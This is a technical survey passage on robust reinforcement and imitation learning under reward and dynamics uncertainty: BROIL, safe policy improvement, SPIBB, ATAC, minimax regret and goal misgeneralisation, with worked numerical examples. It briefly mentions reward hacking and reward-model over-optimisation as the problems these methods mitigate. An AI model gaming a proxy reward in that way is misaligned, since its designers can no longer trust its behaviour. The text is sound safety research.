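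*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an agent that uses no posterior and instead plans for the worst reward among those correlated with a proxy reward. The paper derives a formula for that worst reward, so the agent doesn't need to sample hypotheses, but it again treats every reward in the set alike.

For language models, researchers often train several reward models on human judgements and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) combines the scores for a response y to a prompt x into a single cautious reward:

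r̃(x, y) = −β log E[exp(−r(x, y)/β)]

This is entropic risk with κ = 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from a reference model. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise r̃, so the method is easy to scale.

However, it applies the risk measure to each response separately, while BROIL applies it to the policy's whole return. Suppose one response scores +1 and −1 under two reward models, and another scores −1 and +1. A policy that chooses each response half the time averages 0 under both models, so its worst-case return is 0. Taking each response's worst score first gives −1 for both, so mixing them no longer improves the result.

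*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also takes each response's worst score across reward models, but only after subtracting each model's average score on recorded responses to the same prompt. The amount subtracted differs between reward models, just as the demonstrator's return differs between hypotheses in BROIL.

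## When the environment's dynamics are uncertain too

BROIL's linear program requires the true transition probabilities, and its gradient version requires practice in the environment. An agent that has only recordings of demonstrations may not know the probabilities or be able to practise. It can estimate the probabilities from the recordings, but the estimates will be poor for actions the demonstrator rarely took. A policy that beats the demonstrator in the estimated model may therefore do worse than the demonstrator in the real environment.

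*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studied this problem for an agent that knows the reward and is trying to improve on a policy already in use. BROIL, which Petrik later co-wrote, compares policies in the same way but treats the reward, rather than the dynamics, as uncertain.

### Comparing both policies under the same dynamics

For each state s and action a, the agent has an estimate of the probability of every next state and an error limit e(s, a). It considers dynamics P possible if, for every s and a, the absolute differences between P's probabilities and the estimated ones add up to at most e(s, a). Write Ξ for the set of possible dynamics, π_B for the baseline policy and ρ(π, P) for the return of π under dynamics P. The agent then looks for

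max over π, min over P in Ξ, of [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P) ]

This is the same worst-case margin, taken over possible dynamics instead of rewards. The agent can still copy the baseline, so if Ξ contains the true dynamics, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline in the real environment.

The error limits can come from the data. With S states, A actions and n recorded visits to a state-action pair, Petrik and colleagues show that the following limits all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

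e(s, a) = √( 2 ln(S · A · 2^S / δ) / n )

With 25 states, four actions and 95% confidence, 50 visits give a limit of about 1. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so with 12 visits or fewer the limit doesn't rule out any distribution.

A more common safety test evaluates the two policies separately. It accepts a new policy only if its worst return over Ξ is at least as high as the baseline's best return over Ξ. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test fails badly. The agent makes two decisions. It knows the outcomes of the first, where the optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline. At the second, both policies take the same action, which may earn +10 or −10. The baseline's return is therefore +10 or −10, and the optimal policy's is +11 or −9, so the test rejects the optimal policy even though it earns 1 more than the baseline in either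 case.

The separate test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the optimal policy. But no possible dynamics give the optimal policy −9 and the baseline +10, because both depend on the same uncertain action. Under shared dynamics, the optimal policy beats the baseline by exactly 1 in either case. The separate test would reject even an exact copy of the baseline, since −10 is less than +10.

Subtracting a fixed estimate of the demonstrator's return, as BROIL does with μ̂_E, causes a similar problem when the dynamics are uncertain. Suppose the recordings give the baseline a return of +10, but Ξ still contains the dynamics under which it would get −10. The worst-case margin is then −19 for the optimal policy and −20 for copying. The optimal policy still ranks first, but copying no longer guarantees a margin of zero. To restore that guarantee, the agent has to evaluate the baseline under each P as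 well. This also works when both the reward and the dynamics are uncertain, because copying then has a margin of zero under every combination of the two.

### Hedging with a random policy

As with uncertain rewards, mixing two policies can guarantee an improvement that neither guarantees alone. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, there are two possible dynamics and two policies worth considering:

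| Policy | Return under dynamics 1, 2 | Margin under dynamics 1, 2 | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | 3, 1 | +1, 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, +1 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 2.5, 1.5 | +0.5, +0.5 | **+0.5** |

The random choice guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2. Since the best deterministic policy guarantees zero, no constant multiple of its guarantee reaches 1/2.

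### The cost of caution

A policy that is safe in this sense can still be far from optimal. Petrik and colleagues prove that its optimal regret under the true dynamics is at most the smaller of two quantities. One is the baseline's own optimal regret. The other is

2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × (ē* + ē_B)

where R_max is the largest absolute reward, and ē* and ē_B are the average error limits along the paths of the optimal policy and the baseline. Errors in parts of the environment that neither policy visits do not count. If the agent simply plans as though its estimated model were exact, the corresponding bound uses the largest error limit anywhere, and nothing ensures that the policy matches the baseline. Petrik and colleagues call that bound weaker. It usually is, but if the error limit is the same everywhere, ē* + ē_B is twice the maximum.

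With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the formula multiplies the sum of the two average errors by 180, while no policy can be more than 20 below the optimum. The formula is therefore informative only if the errors add up to less than about 0.11. If each is 0.01, the optimal regret is at most 3.6, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 in the 25-state example requires about 500,000 visits to each pair. With realistic amounts of data, the theorem's useful guarantee is that the policy is no worse than the baseline.

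### Why uncertain rewards are easier to handle

When the dynamics are known, a policy's margin is linear in the reward. Finding the worst reward therefore takes one sum per reward for a finite list, and one linear program for a set described by linear constraints.

A policy's return is not linear in the dynamics, because the occupancies depend on the dynamics and probabilities multiply along a path. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 if it gets through two doors, which open with probabilities p and q, so its return is pq. If one door always opens and the other never does, the return is 0, whichever door it is. Averaging those two cases gives dynamics in which each door opens half the time, and the return is then 1/4.

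This alone does not make the problem hard. An algorithm can find the worst dynamics for a single policy by working backwards from future returns and choosing, for each state and action, the next-state probabilities that lead to the lowest return. It can make each choice independently because the error limits apply separately to each state-action pair.

This method fails for the margin because the same dynamics have to make the learner's return low and the baseline's high. If both policies take the same action in some state, a bad outcome there lowers both returns. Whether it lowers the margin depends on how often each policy reaches the state and what happens afterwards, which depend on the dynamics elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues prove that even evaluating the worst-case margin of one fixed policy is NP-hard. Their proof translates a logical formula into an environment where some transitions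 represent variables being true or false. The margin reaches its lowest value only if one set of transitions satisfies every clause of the formula. A fast algorithm for the margin would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

If there were only a few candidate dynamics, evaluating a policy would be easy again, since the agent could check it under each one. Finding the best policy would still be awkward, because a policy has different occupancies under each candidate, and the constraint that they all come from the same policy is not linear. BROIL's program avoids this problem because it uses the same occupancies for every reward hypothesis.

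Using the best possible policy as the comparator does not help. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) note that Xu and Mannor had already proved a similar hardness result for worst-case optimal regret. In *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline*, Liu and Seiler (2025) study linear control systems and compare a controller with the best one that knows both the true system and all future disturbances, evaluating both under the same realisation of the uncertainty. The real controller lacks that knowledge, so it cannot guarantee zero regret by copying the comparator. Their method also replaces a nonlinear dependence on the uncertainty with a linear fit, which makes the solution approximate.

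### An approximate algorithm

Minimising baseline regret is tractable in the special case where the agent knows exactly what the baseline's actions do. The baseline's return is then the same under every P in Ξ, so minimising regret is equivalent to maximising the agent's worst-case return, which takes polynomial time.

Petrik and colleagues turn this into an approximate algorithm. It sets e(s, a) to zero for the baseline's action in each state, so that only departures from the baseline count as uncertain. It leaves the other error limits unchanged and computes the policy with the highest worst-case return. In the example with two decisions, the algorithm treats the shared action as certain and correctly chooses the optimal policy. But the guarantee does not hold in general, because the true dynamics may lie outside the reduced set.

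They offer two reasons for ignoring these errors. The baseline often generated the data, so the agent has seen the baseline's actions many times, and mistakes about the dynamics often affect both policies alike. Their experiments rely mainly on the second reason. One experiment used a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows to represent customers using a website. The baseline ignored the rows, which represented factors such as customer satisfaction, and a random policy collected the data. On average over 40 runs, the algorithm improved on the baseline and did much better than the alternatives when data were scarce. Planning as though the estimated model were exact could do much worse than the baseline.

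In the other experiment, the agent bought and sold energy using a battery. It knew the battery's physics but had to estimate how prices moved between ten levels. The baseline was a policy computed with only three price levels. The algorithm had the best average over five runs in most cases. The agent's actions did not affect how prices moved, so this was a favourable setting for ignoring shared errors. Both experiments report averages, which give little information about how often individual runs fell below the baseline.

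### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, left this algorithm out of their own comparisons. They objected that it amounts to trusting the estimated model completely if the baseline sometimes takes every action, that it is too slow to test thoroughly, and that the extra check needed to make it safe always failed in their experiments. Their alternative, SPIBB, uses a simple rule:

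- If the data contain fewer than N∧ examples of an action in a state, give that action the same probability as the baseline does.
- Give all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated return.

Suppose a delivery robot's baseline takes the road with probability 0.60, the lawn with 0.35 and an alley with 0.05, and the data contain 60, 35 and 5 trips by these routes. The estimated returns are 5, 6 and 9. An agent that maximises estimated return always takes the alley, even though its estimate comes from only five trips. With N∧ = 10, SPIBB takes the alley 5% of the time, as the baseline does, and the lawn 95% of the time.

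With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( 2 ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) / N∧ ) − (estimated improvement)

and V_max is the largest possible absolute return. N∧ is a setting that the designer chooses, so the formula applies even if some actions never appear in the data. But the guarantee is extremely loose. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 cells with four actions, a discount of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take an N∧ of about 33 million.

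The case for SPIBB therefore rests on its experiments, which were unusually thorough. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy and measured its true return, and repeated this 100,000 times. They reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1%. The second measure is CVaR again, but over random datasets instead of reward hypotheses. On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary planning in the estimated model improved the mean but sometimes produced terrible policies, even with large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, apart from slight failures with a low N∧ and only ten trajectories. An agent that maximised its worst-case return did worse than ordinary planning. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data,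 and never went to the goal.

SPIBB's advantage depends on the quality of the baseline. On random environments with 50 states, ordinary planning was safe and outperformed SPIBB on small datasets when the baseline was poor. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. On a simulated helicopter, a neural-network version of SPIBB improved mean performance at every N∧ from 1 upwards, but improved the worst 10% of runs only when N∧ was at least 8.

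Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. If the alley's estimated return were 2 instead of 9, the original rule would still take it 5% of the time, while the variant would avoid it. The variant has no safety guarantee, since five unlucky trips could make a good route look bad. In the tests it was usually safer and performed better, probably because the baseline tended to choose better actions than average. When a random policy collected the data instead, the original rule did slightly better.

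*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the cut-off with a budget, ε. In each state, the agent multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's error limit, and the total may not exceed ε. If the error limits are 1/√n, moving probability from the road to the lawn adds 0.30 to the total per unit moved, and moving it to the alley adds 0.58. With ε = 0.1, the robot could move 0.34 of its probability to the lawn or 0.17 to the alley. Simão and colleagues report that this method has a looser guarantee than SPIBB but finds better policies in practice.

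### When the agent has only recordings of the baseline

SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities, which are rarely available when the baseline is a person. Simão and colleagues estimate them by counting. If the recordings contain 100 visits to a state and the demonstrator turned left in 30 of them, the estimated probability of turning left is 0.3. They assign equal probability to every action in states that do not appear in the recordings. This is a simple form of behavioural cloning, and SPIBB uses the resulting policy as its baseline.

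The guarantee still applies to the true baseline, but the permitted shortfall grows by

2R_max/(1 − γ) × √( (3 · S · A + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

where N is the number of recorded trajectories, and the chance of failure grows by 2δ′. With 25 states, four actions, a discount of 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping this extra shortfall below 1 takes about 250,000 trajectories, compared with about 1,200 for averaging ten feature counts to within 1.

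The proof also relies on an informal argument to limit the distance between the clone's visits and the recorded ones. Simão and colleagues argue that this distance must be smaller than for an independent dataset, because the clone comes from the same recordings, but they do not derive this. In their experiments, the method performed almost as well with an estimated baseline as with a known one, and it clearly beat its competitors, particularly with small datasets.

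### Pessimism relative to the baseline

Counting visits works only if the same states recur. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, carry the shared comparison over to neural networks. Their method, ATAC, trains a policy against a second network, the critic, whose output f(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. The critic's training looks for estimates that fit the data but make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions:

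min over f of [ L(π, f) + β × (inconsistency of f with the data) ]

L(π, f) = average over recorded (s, a) of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

Here f(s, π) is the average of f over the policy's actions in state s. An estimate is inconsistent if it differs from the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise L against the worst f.

The objective has no explicit rule for falling back on the baseline, but a policy that copies the baseline has L = 0 for every critic f, so a departure is worthwhile only if L is positive even under the worst f. The true return estimates for π are perfectly consistent, and for them L equals (1 − γ) times π's true margin over the baseline. The worst f gives an L no higher than this, so maximising the worst-case L raises a lower limit on the margin. Since copying the baseline gives zero, the best policy has a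 true margin of at least zero.

This holds for every β, provided that the data are unlimited, the critic can represent the true return estimates and the policy network can represent the baseline. With N recorded steps, the possible shortfall is of the order of

V_max/(1 − γ) × √(d/N) + β V_max² d / ((1 − γ)N)

plus any error from imperfect optimisation, where d measures the complexity of the networks. The shortfall therefore still vanishes as data accumulate if β grows more slowly than N.

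At β = 0, the critic's training ignores the recorded rewards and transitions, and the method becomes a form of adversarial imitation. A designer can start there and raise β gradually. This doesn't work for an agent that maximises its worst-case return, because at β = 0 its critic can give every policy the lowest possible score, leaving the agent no basis for choosing between them. In one test with a simulated hopping robot, ATAC outperformed the data-collecting policy at β values from 0.01 to 10, while the version that maximises worst-case return did so only within a narrow range.

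On recordings that mixed mediocre and expert hopping, ATAC scored 111.9, compared with 46.5 for absolute pessimism and 64.7 for the policy that collected the data. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Cheng and colleagues chose β for each dataset by testing policies in the environment.

The results on human demonstrations were much worse. On a pen-handling task, the recorded behaviour scored 207.8 and ATAC only 53.1, and on a hammering task they scored 25.4 and 1.5. No other method in the comparison beat the recorded behaviour on these datasets either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy networks could not represent the recorded behaviour. The guarantee fails when the policy cannot copy the demonstrator, which is a serious weakness for imitation learning because the demonstrators are often people.

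### When the demonstrator knew more than the recordings contain

Even unlimited recordings can mislead if they omit information the demonstrator acted on. Suppose motivated people are more likely to enrol in job training and would have earned more anyway. If the records do not include motivation, the training looks more effective than it is.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, frame this as a worst-case problem for a single decision, whether to treat someone with observed characteristics x. They assume that knowing the hidden factors would change the odds of treatment by a factor of at most Λ. If half of the people with some profile were treated and Λ = 2, each person's true probability of treatment lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Together with the data, this assumption gives upper and lower limits on the average outcome with and without treatment,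 and therefore on the average treatment effect τ(x).

If the baseline treats people with characteristics x with probability π_B(x), and a new policy does so with probability π(x), the expected gain for them is

(π(x) − π_B(x)) × τ(x)

When τ(x) could be positive or negative, changing the baseline's decision in either direction could do harm. With no restrictions on the policy, the best worst-case rule is therefore to treat everyone with characteristics x if the lower limit on τ(x) is above zero, treat no one if the upper limit is below zero, and otherwise keep the baseline's decision. Jin and colleagues prove this for a baseline that treats nobody, where the rule is to treat only if the lower limit is above zero.

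Suppose average earnings for people with a given profile would be between 4 and 9 with training and between 3 and 6 without it. The effect of training is then between −2 and +6, so the rule keeps current practice, whether that means training them or not. An agent that maximised the worst-case outcome would train them all, because 4 is more than 3, and could leave them 2 worse off on average than without training.

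The bounds on the effect compare the worst outcome of one action with the best outcome of the other, as the separate safety test does. Assuming the same dynamics or hidden factors for both policies removes uncertainty only where they act alike. Where they differ, the agent needs evidence that the new action is better.

In data from a large American job-training study, a method that ignored hidden factors recommended training for nearly everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for stronger hidden factors, their method recommended it for a smaller group with more education and lower previous earnings. The data do not determine the right value of Λ, so Jin and colleagues suggest choosing it by leaving out each observed characteristic in turn, measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assuming that the hidden factors matter about as much.

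## When to compare with the demonstrator and when to maximise return

BROIL can score a policy by its return under each reward hypothesis (the return form) or by its margin over the demonstrator (the margin form). The two forms give the same result when λ = 1 or when the demonstrator's return is the same under every hypothesis. Otherwise, they can lead to very different policies.

### What the subtraction cancels

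Suppose someone rewrites hypothesis i so that every policy's return changes from ρ to kᵢρ + bᵢ, where kᵢ is a positive number. The margin becomes

(kᵢ ρ(π, rᵢ) + bᵢ) − (kᵢ ρ(π_E, rᵢ) + bᵢ) = kᵢ [ ρ(π, rᵢ) − ρ(π_E, rᵢ) ]

so bᵢ disappears. Constant rewards and potential shaping, which demonstrations cannot reveal, change only bᵢ.

When an agent maximises its worst-case return, its choice of policy still depends on bᵢ. In the four-policy example, adding a constant to r2 changed the agent's choice from the cautious policy to the refined one, and adding a constant above 12 would change it to the shortcut.

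A posterior does not solve the problem, because the demonstrations do not update the prior over bᵢ. If the prior allows a wide range of constants, the tail of the return distribution consists mostly of hypotheses with low constants, whatever the policy does. Suppose policy U has a margin of 2 ± 3 (mean and standard deviation, normally distributed) and policy V has a margin of exactly 1. At α = 0.95 and λ = 0, U's CVaR is 2 − 2.06 × 3, or about −4.2, so the margin form chooses V.

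Now suppose the demonstrator's return is known except for an independent constant of 0 ± 1 per step. With a discount of 0.95, this adds 0 ± 20 to every return. Leaving out the known part, the return form scores U at 2 − 2.06 × √(9 + 400), or −39.7, and V at 1 − 2.06 × 20, or −40.2. It therefore chooses U, because the uncertainty that no policy can affect is so large that U's own risk barely lowers its score.

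### When the shift does not cancel

Adding a constant to the reward at each step is harmless only if every policy collects it for the same number of steps. On the tiled floor, where the episode ends at the exit, suppose each tile gives a reward of −1. The direct route then has a return of −2.71 and the detour −3.44. Adding 2 to the reward for each tile changes the returns to +2.71 and +3.44, which makes the detour better. Different routes are now optimal under the two rewards, so we can tell them apart from demonstrations, and the margin ought to change. If the exit also gave a reward of 2 on every later step, each route would gain 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and their order would stay the same.

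Potential shaping has a similar exception. In an episode that ends after T steps, the added terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes only if Φ is zero wherever episodes end. The second cancels in the margin only if the learner and the demonstrator have the same distribution of starting states. Demonstrations with a different distribution of starting states, or recordings that stop early, can therefore bring the arbitrary constants back into the margin.

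### Differences of scale

The factor kᵢ does not cancel, but it cannot change the sign of a margin. Rescaling the rewards therefore doesn't change which policies match or beat the demonstrator under every hypothesis, but it can change how those policies rank by their worst margin. The refined policy has margins of +1 under r1 and +0.5 under r2. A mixture that takes the shortcut in one episode out of ten and otherwise follows the refined policy has margins of +1.9 and +0.15, so its worst margin is lower. Multiplying r2 by ten reverses the ranking, because the refined policy's worst margin becomes +1 and the mixture's becomes +1.5.

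CVaR is more sensitive to scale because it averages margins from different hypotheses. At α = 0.8, the shortcut's CVaR is 3.5, but multiplying r2 by ten lowers it to −10. Changing a reward's units can therefore change whether a policy meets a requirement that CVaR be at least zero, but not whether it meets a requirement on the probability of matching the demonstrator.

Published methods scale reward weights differently. Brown and colleagues give the weights a Euclidean length of 1, while the appendix of Javed and colleagues describes weights whose absolute values add up to 1. A reward that depends on a single feature is the same size under both rules, but one spread evenly over nine features is three times larger under the Euclidean rule. It will therefore appear in the tail more often under that rule if its margins are negative.

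### Choosing a reference point

The problem of the zero point also arises in a related setting in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). A designer writes a reward function for certain training environments, and the robot treats it as evidence about the reward the designer intended. If the training map contained dirt and grass but no lava, the written reward gives no evidence about lava, because any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour. The robot samples rewards from a posterior and plans for the worst of them, so it avoids lava.

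They prove that adding a constant to the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. The worst-case plan can still change. Suppose action 1 beats action 2 by 5 under nine sampled rewards and loses by 1 under the tenth. If the features make action 2 worth zero under every reward, action 1 has a worst case of −1 and the robot picks action 2. If they make action 1 worth zero instead, action 2 has a worst case of −5 and the robot picks action 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they compared three:

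- **The initial state.** Its features are set to zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **Training feature counts.** These are the average features that the robot would collect by following the written reward in the training environment. When uncertain, the robot tries to reproduce them.
- **Other trajectories.** For each sampled reward, the robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories.

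The training feature counts performed best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a trajectory like those from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparing with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

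Subtracting the training feature counts is nearly the same calculation as subtracting μ̂_E, except that a simulated robot supplies the demonstrations. As in the example with two actions, any such subtraction makes the behaviour that scores zero under every reward the default, and another behaviour has to beat it under all of them. This is a defect if the zero is an accident of the feature encoding, but useful if the designer has chosen a good default.

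### Comparing with the best possible policy

An agent can also remove bᵢ by subtracting the best achievable return under each hypothesis, because the constant raises that return too. It then minimises its largest optimal regret. Brown and colleagues mention similar advantages for this criterion and cite Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based reward elicitation for Markov decision processes* (2009). The invariance argument therefore supports using some reference point, but it does not favour the demonstrator over the best policy.

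One difference is that optimal regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose an agent can choose P or Q, and later T becomes available too:

| Policy | Return under r1, r2 | Largest regret without T | Largest regret with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 0 | **2** | 6 |
| Q | 3, 2 | 3 | **4** |
| T | 0, 6 | – | 6 |

Without T, the best return under r2 is 2 and the agent prefers P. Adding T raises the best return under r2 to 6. P returns zero under r2, so its regret there rises from 2 to 6 and the agent switches to Q. The agent switches even though it does not choose T and the returns of P and Q have not changed.

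An agent that can mix policies would mix P and T here, so T would no longer be irrelevant. But the effect is still strong for other values. If T had a return of −100 under r1, the agent would go from following P in 60% of episodes to never following it, while using T in fewer than 1%.

A fixed baseline avoids this reversal. Against a demonstrator with returns of 2 and 1, the worst margins are −1 for P, +1 for Q and −2 for T, so the agent chooses Q whether or not T is available. The choice still depends on the demonstrator. Against one with returns of 5 and 0, the worst margins are 0, −2 and −5, so the agent chooses P, again with or without T.

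Optimal regret also counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size, whereas a worst-case margin puts matching the demonstrator's performance ahead of any larger gain. In the four-policy example, the largest optimal regret is 10 for the demonstrator, 4 for the shortcut, 16 for the cautious policy and 9 for the refined one. An agent that minimises it chooses the shortcut, because every other policy gives up a large gain under r1, even though the shortcut is worse than the demonstrator by 3 under r2.

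If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by the same amount under every hypothesis, the two criteria rank policies in the same order. This includes the case where the demonstrator is optimal under every hypothesis.

### A setting where the best policy is a fair standard

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues apply optimal regret to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from training. In one task, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. A policy that just goes to the corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

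Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training can only find a policy within ε of the best average return. If the two goals conflict in at most a fraction ε of training mazes, a policy that always goes to the corner can meet that standard. A policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret cannot fail this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that its average return is within ε of the best on any mixture of mazes it meets after training.

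The proof works because the mouse can see the maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze and achieve a worst-case regret of zero. An agent that is uncertain about its reward cannot see which hypothesis is true, and usually no single policy is optimal under every hypothesis. The agent then cannot achieve zero optimal regret, but it can still achieve a margin of zero by copying the demonstrator.

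The paper also finds that maximising the worst-case return can lead to goal misgeneralisation if some mazes allow only a low return. This happens for the same reason as in the example of the delivery robot's motor start-up cost. An unsolvable maze gives the lowest return whatever the policy, so training on it doesn't teach the mouse anything about cheese.

In the experiments, ordinary training on random mazes led to the wrong goal until the two goals conflicted in about 10% of training mazes for two tasks and 1% for the third. The regret-based methods trained more often on mazes where the current policy's estimated regret was high. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all of them learned the right goal when the goals conflicted in 1% of mazes. The most flexible method, given exact values for the best possible return, was robust in every task even when the goals conflicted in as few as 0.001%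 of mazes.

Without those exact values, the same method did worse than ordinary training on a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The method estimated the best possible return in each maze as the highest return seen there so far. In mazes with few chests, the mouse seldom got a high return by chance, so the estimate was poor. Estimating a demonstrator's return is easier, because the agent only has to average the returns in recordings, not discover an optimal policy. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true reward is known, so their results do not test either criterion under reward uncertainty.

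*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of minimax regret. Once the agent has reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, training selects only mazes where regret can't be reduced further, so the agent stops learning even if it could still improve in other mazes. The paper's refined algorithm continues to learn in such cases. Worst-case margins have a similar problem. If the demonstrator is optimal under one hypothesis, the best worst-case margin is zero, so an exact copy of the demonstrator ties with a policy that matches it under that hypothesis and does better under others. Giving some weight to the mean margin breaks the tie in favour of the better policy.

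### The two forms on a grid

Brown and colleagues compared the two forms on their grid of white and red cells, where the single demonstration avoids red cells but doesn't show how large the penalty for entering them is. The shortest path from the top right to the exit crosses red cells. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set α = 0.95.

| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Return form, λ = 0 | Takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
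| Margin form, λ = 0 | Avoids red completely |
| Margin form, higher λ | Becomes more willing to take the shortcut |
| Either form, λ = 1 | Takes the shortcut through red cells |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Acts very randomly, sometimes crossing red and sometimes moving away from the exit |
| LPAL, adapted | Avoids red, but acts randomly and does not always finish quickly |

Maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrator's feature counts while keeping the actions as random as possible. Brown and colleagues adapted LPAL to allow weights of either sign. Finishing with fewer white cells than the demonstrator then counts as a loss under some reward, which the policy can avoid by wasting steps.

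The more cautious setting of the return form crosses red because, as Brown and colleagues explain, this policy has to do well even under rewards that penalise white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more. The tiled floor illustrates this, with the detour as the demonstration. Suppose two hypotheses remain, both with weights of Euclidean length 1. Under A, the penalty is 0.6 for a white tile and 0.8 for a red tile, and under B the penalties are 0.1 and 0.995.

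| Route | Return under A, B | Worst return | Margin under A, B | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, across red | −1.81, −1.08 | **−1.81** | +0.26, −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Detour | −2.06, −0.34 | −2.06 | 0, 0 | **0** |

Both routes have their worst return under A, where walking is heavily penalised, so the return form selects the shorter one. The demonstrator is also penalised for walking, so most of that penalty cancels out in the margin form, which depends more on B.

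The scale of the rewards also matters. If the designer fixes the penalty for a white tile at 1, the penalty for a red tile is 1.33 under A and 9.95 under B. The direct route then has returns of −3.01 and −10.77, against −3.44 for the detour under both. With the return form, the agent now avoids red, although the best route under each hypothesis is unchanged. With the margin form, it takes the detour on either scale.

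Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior samples rather than on a true reward. The return form had the flattest distribution of returns, and the margin form had the better tail relative to the demonstrator. Both did much better than maximum-entropy IRL and LPAL.

Each BROIL policy was certain to score at least as well as any competitor on its own criterion, because it exactly maximises that criterion over the same 2,000 samples. The experiment shows how the two forms differ in behaviour and how much worse the other methods do if the posterior is right, but not which form would achieve a higher return under the demonstrator's actual reward. LPAL was also at a disadvantage because it was run without the knowledge of the signs that allows it to improve on a demonstrator.

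### Tests in larger environments

Javed and colleagues tested the policy-gradient version, PG-BROIL, on three tasks with demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot collects rubbish in a white area and should stay out of the grey border. In Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target, sometimes past a region of unknown value. The third task is the Atari game Boxing. In all three, Bayesian REX inferred the posterior from a few comparisons between demonstrations.

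The table gives average results per episode for TrashBot and Reacher. RAIL is a version of GAIL that avoids bad outcomes caused by chance.

| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps on target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
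| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward (Bayesian REX) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | **8.4** | **0.1** | **102.0** | **1.7** |

The comparison with the mean reward is the most informative because both methods use the same kind of posterior and differ mainly in what they optimise. All three tests use the return form, so they are evidence only for hedging between rewards.

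The TrashBot result is also harder to interpret than it looks. The reward had three features: being in white, being in grey and picking up rubbish. Every episode lasted 100 steps. If each position counts as either white or grey, as the description suggests, the total reward is

100 w_white + (w_grey − w_white) × (steps in grey) + w_rubbish × (pieces collected)

The first term is the same for every policy, but it can easily be the largest. A white weight of −0.3 lowers every policy's return by 30, while collecting eight pieces at a weight of 0.5 adds only 4. The hypothesis with the lowest return is therefore likely to be the one with the lowest white weight. At the reported settings (20 sampled rewards, α = 0.95, λ = 0.8), that hypothesis gets an extra fifth of the total weight in the objective.

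In the one posterior sample that Javed and colleagues analysed, the white and rubbish weights had a correlation of −0.46, so hypotheses with a low white weight tended to value rubbish more highly. PG-BROIL may have collected more rubbish because of this correlation rather than because hedging is generally better. The margin form would cancel the first term if the recordings also lasted 100 steps, so running it on TrashBot would be a useful test.

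Training difficulties may also explain some of the gap. The mean reward penalised grey and gave roughly equal weights to white and rubbish. If those weights were positive, the policy that maximised this reward would also collect rubbish and avoid grey, but the trained policy collected only 1.6 pieces. In a separate comparison in the appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces and spent 2.0 steps in grey, so its lead in avoiding grey is less secure than the main result suggests.

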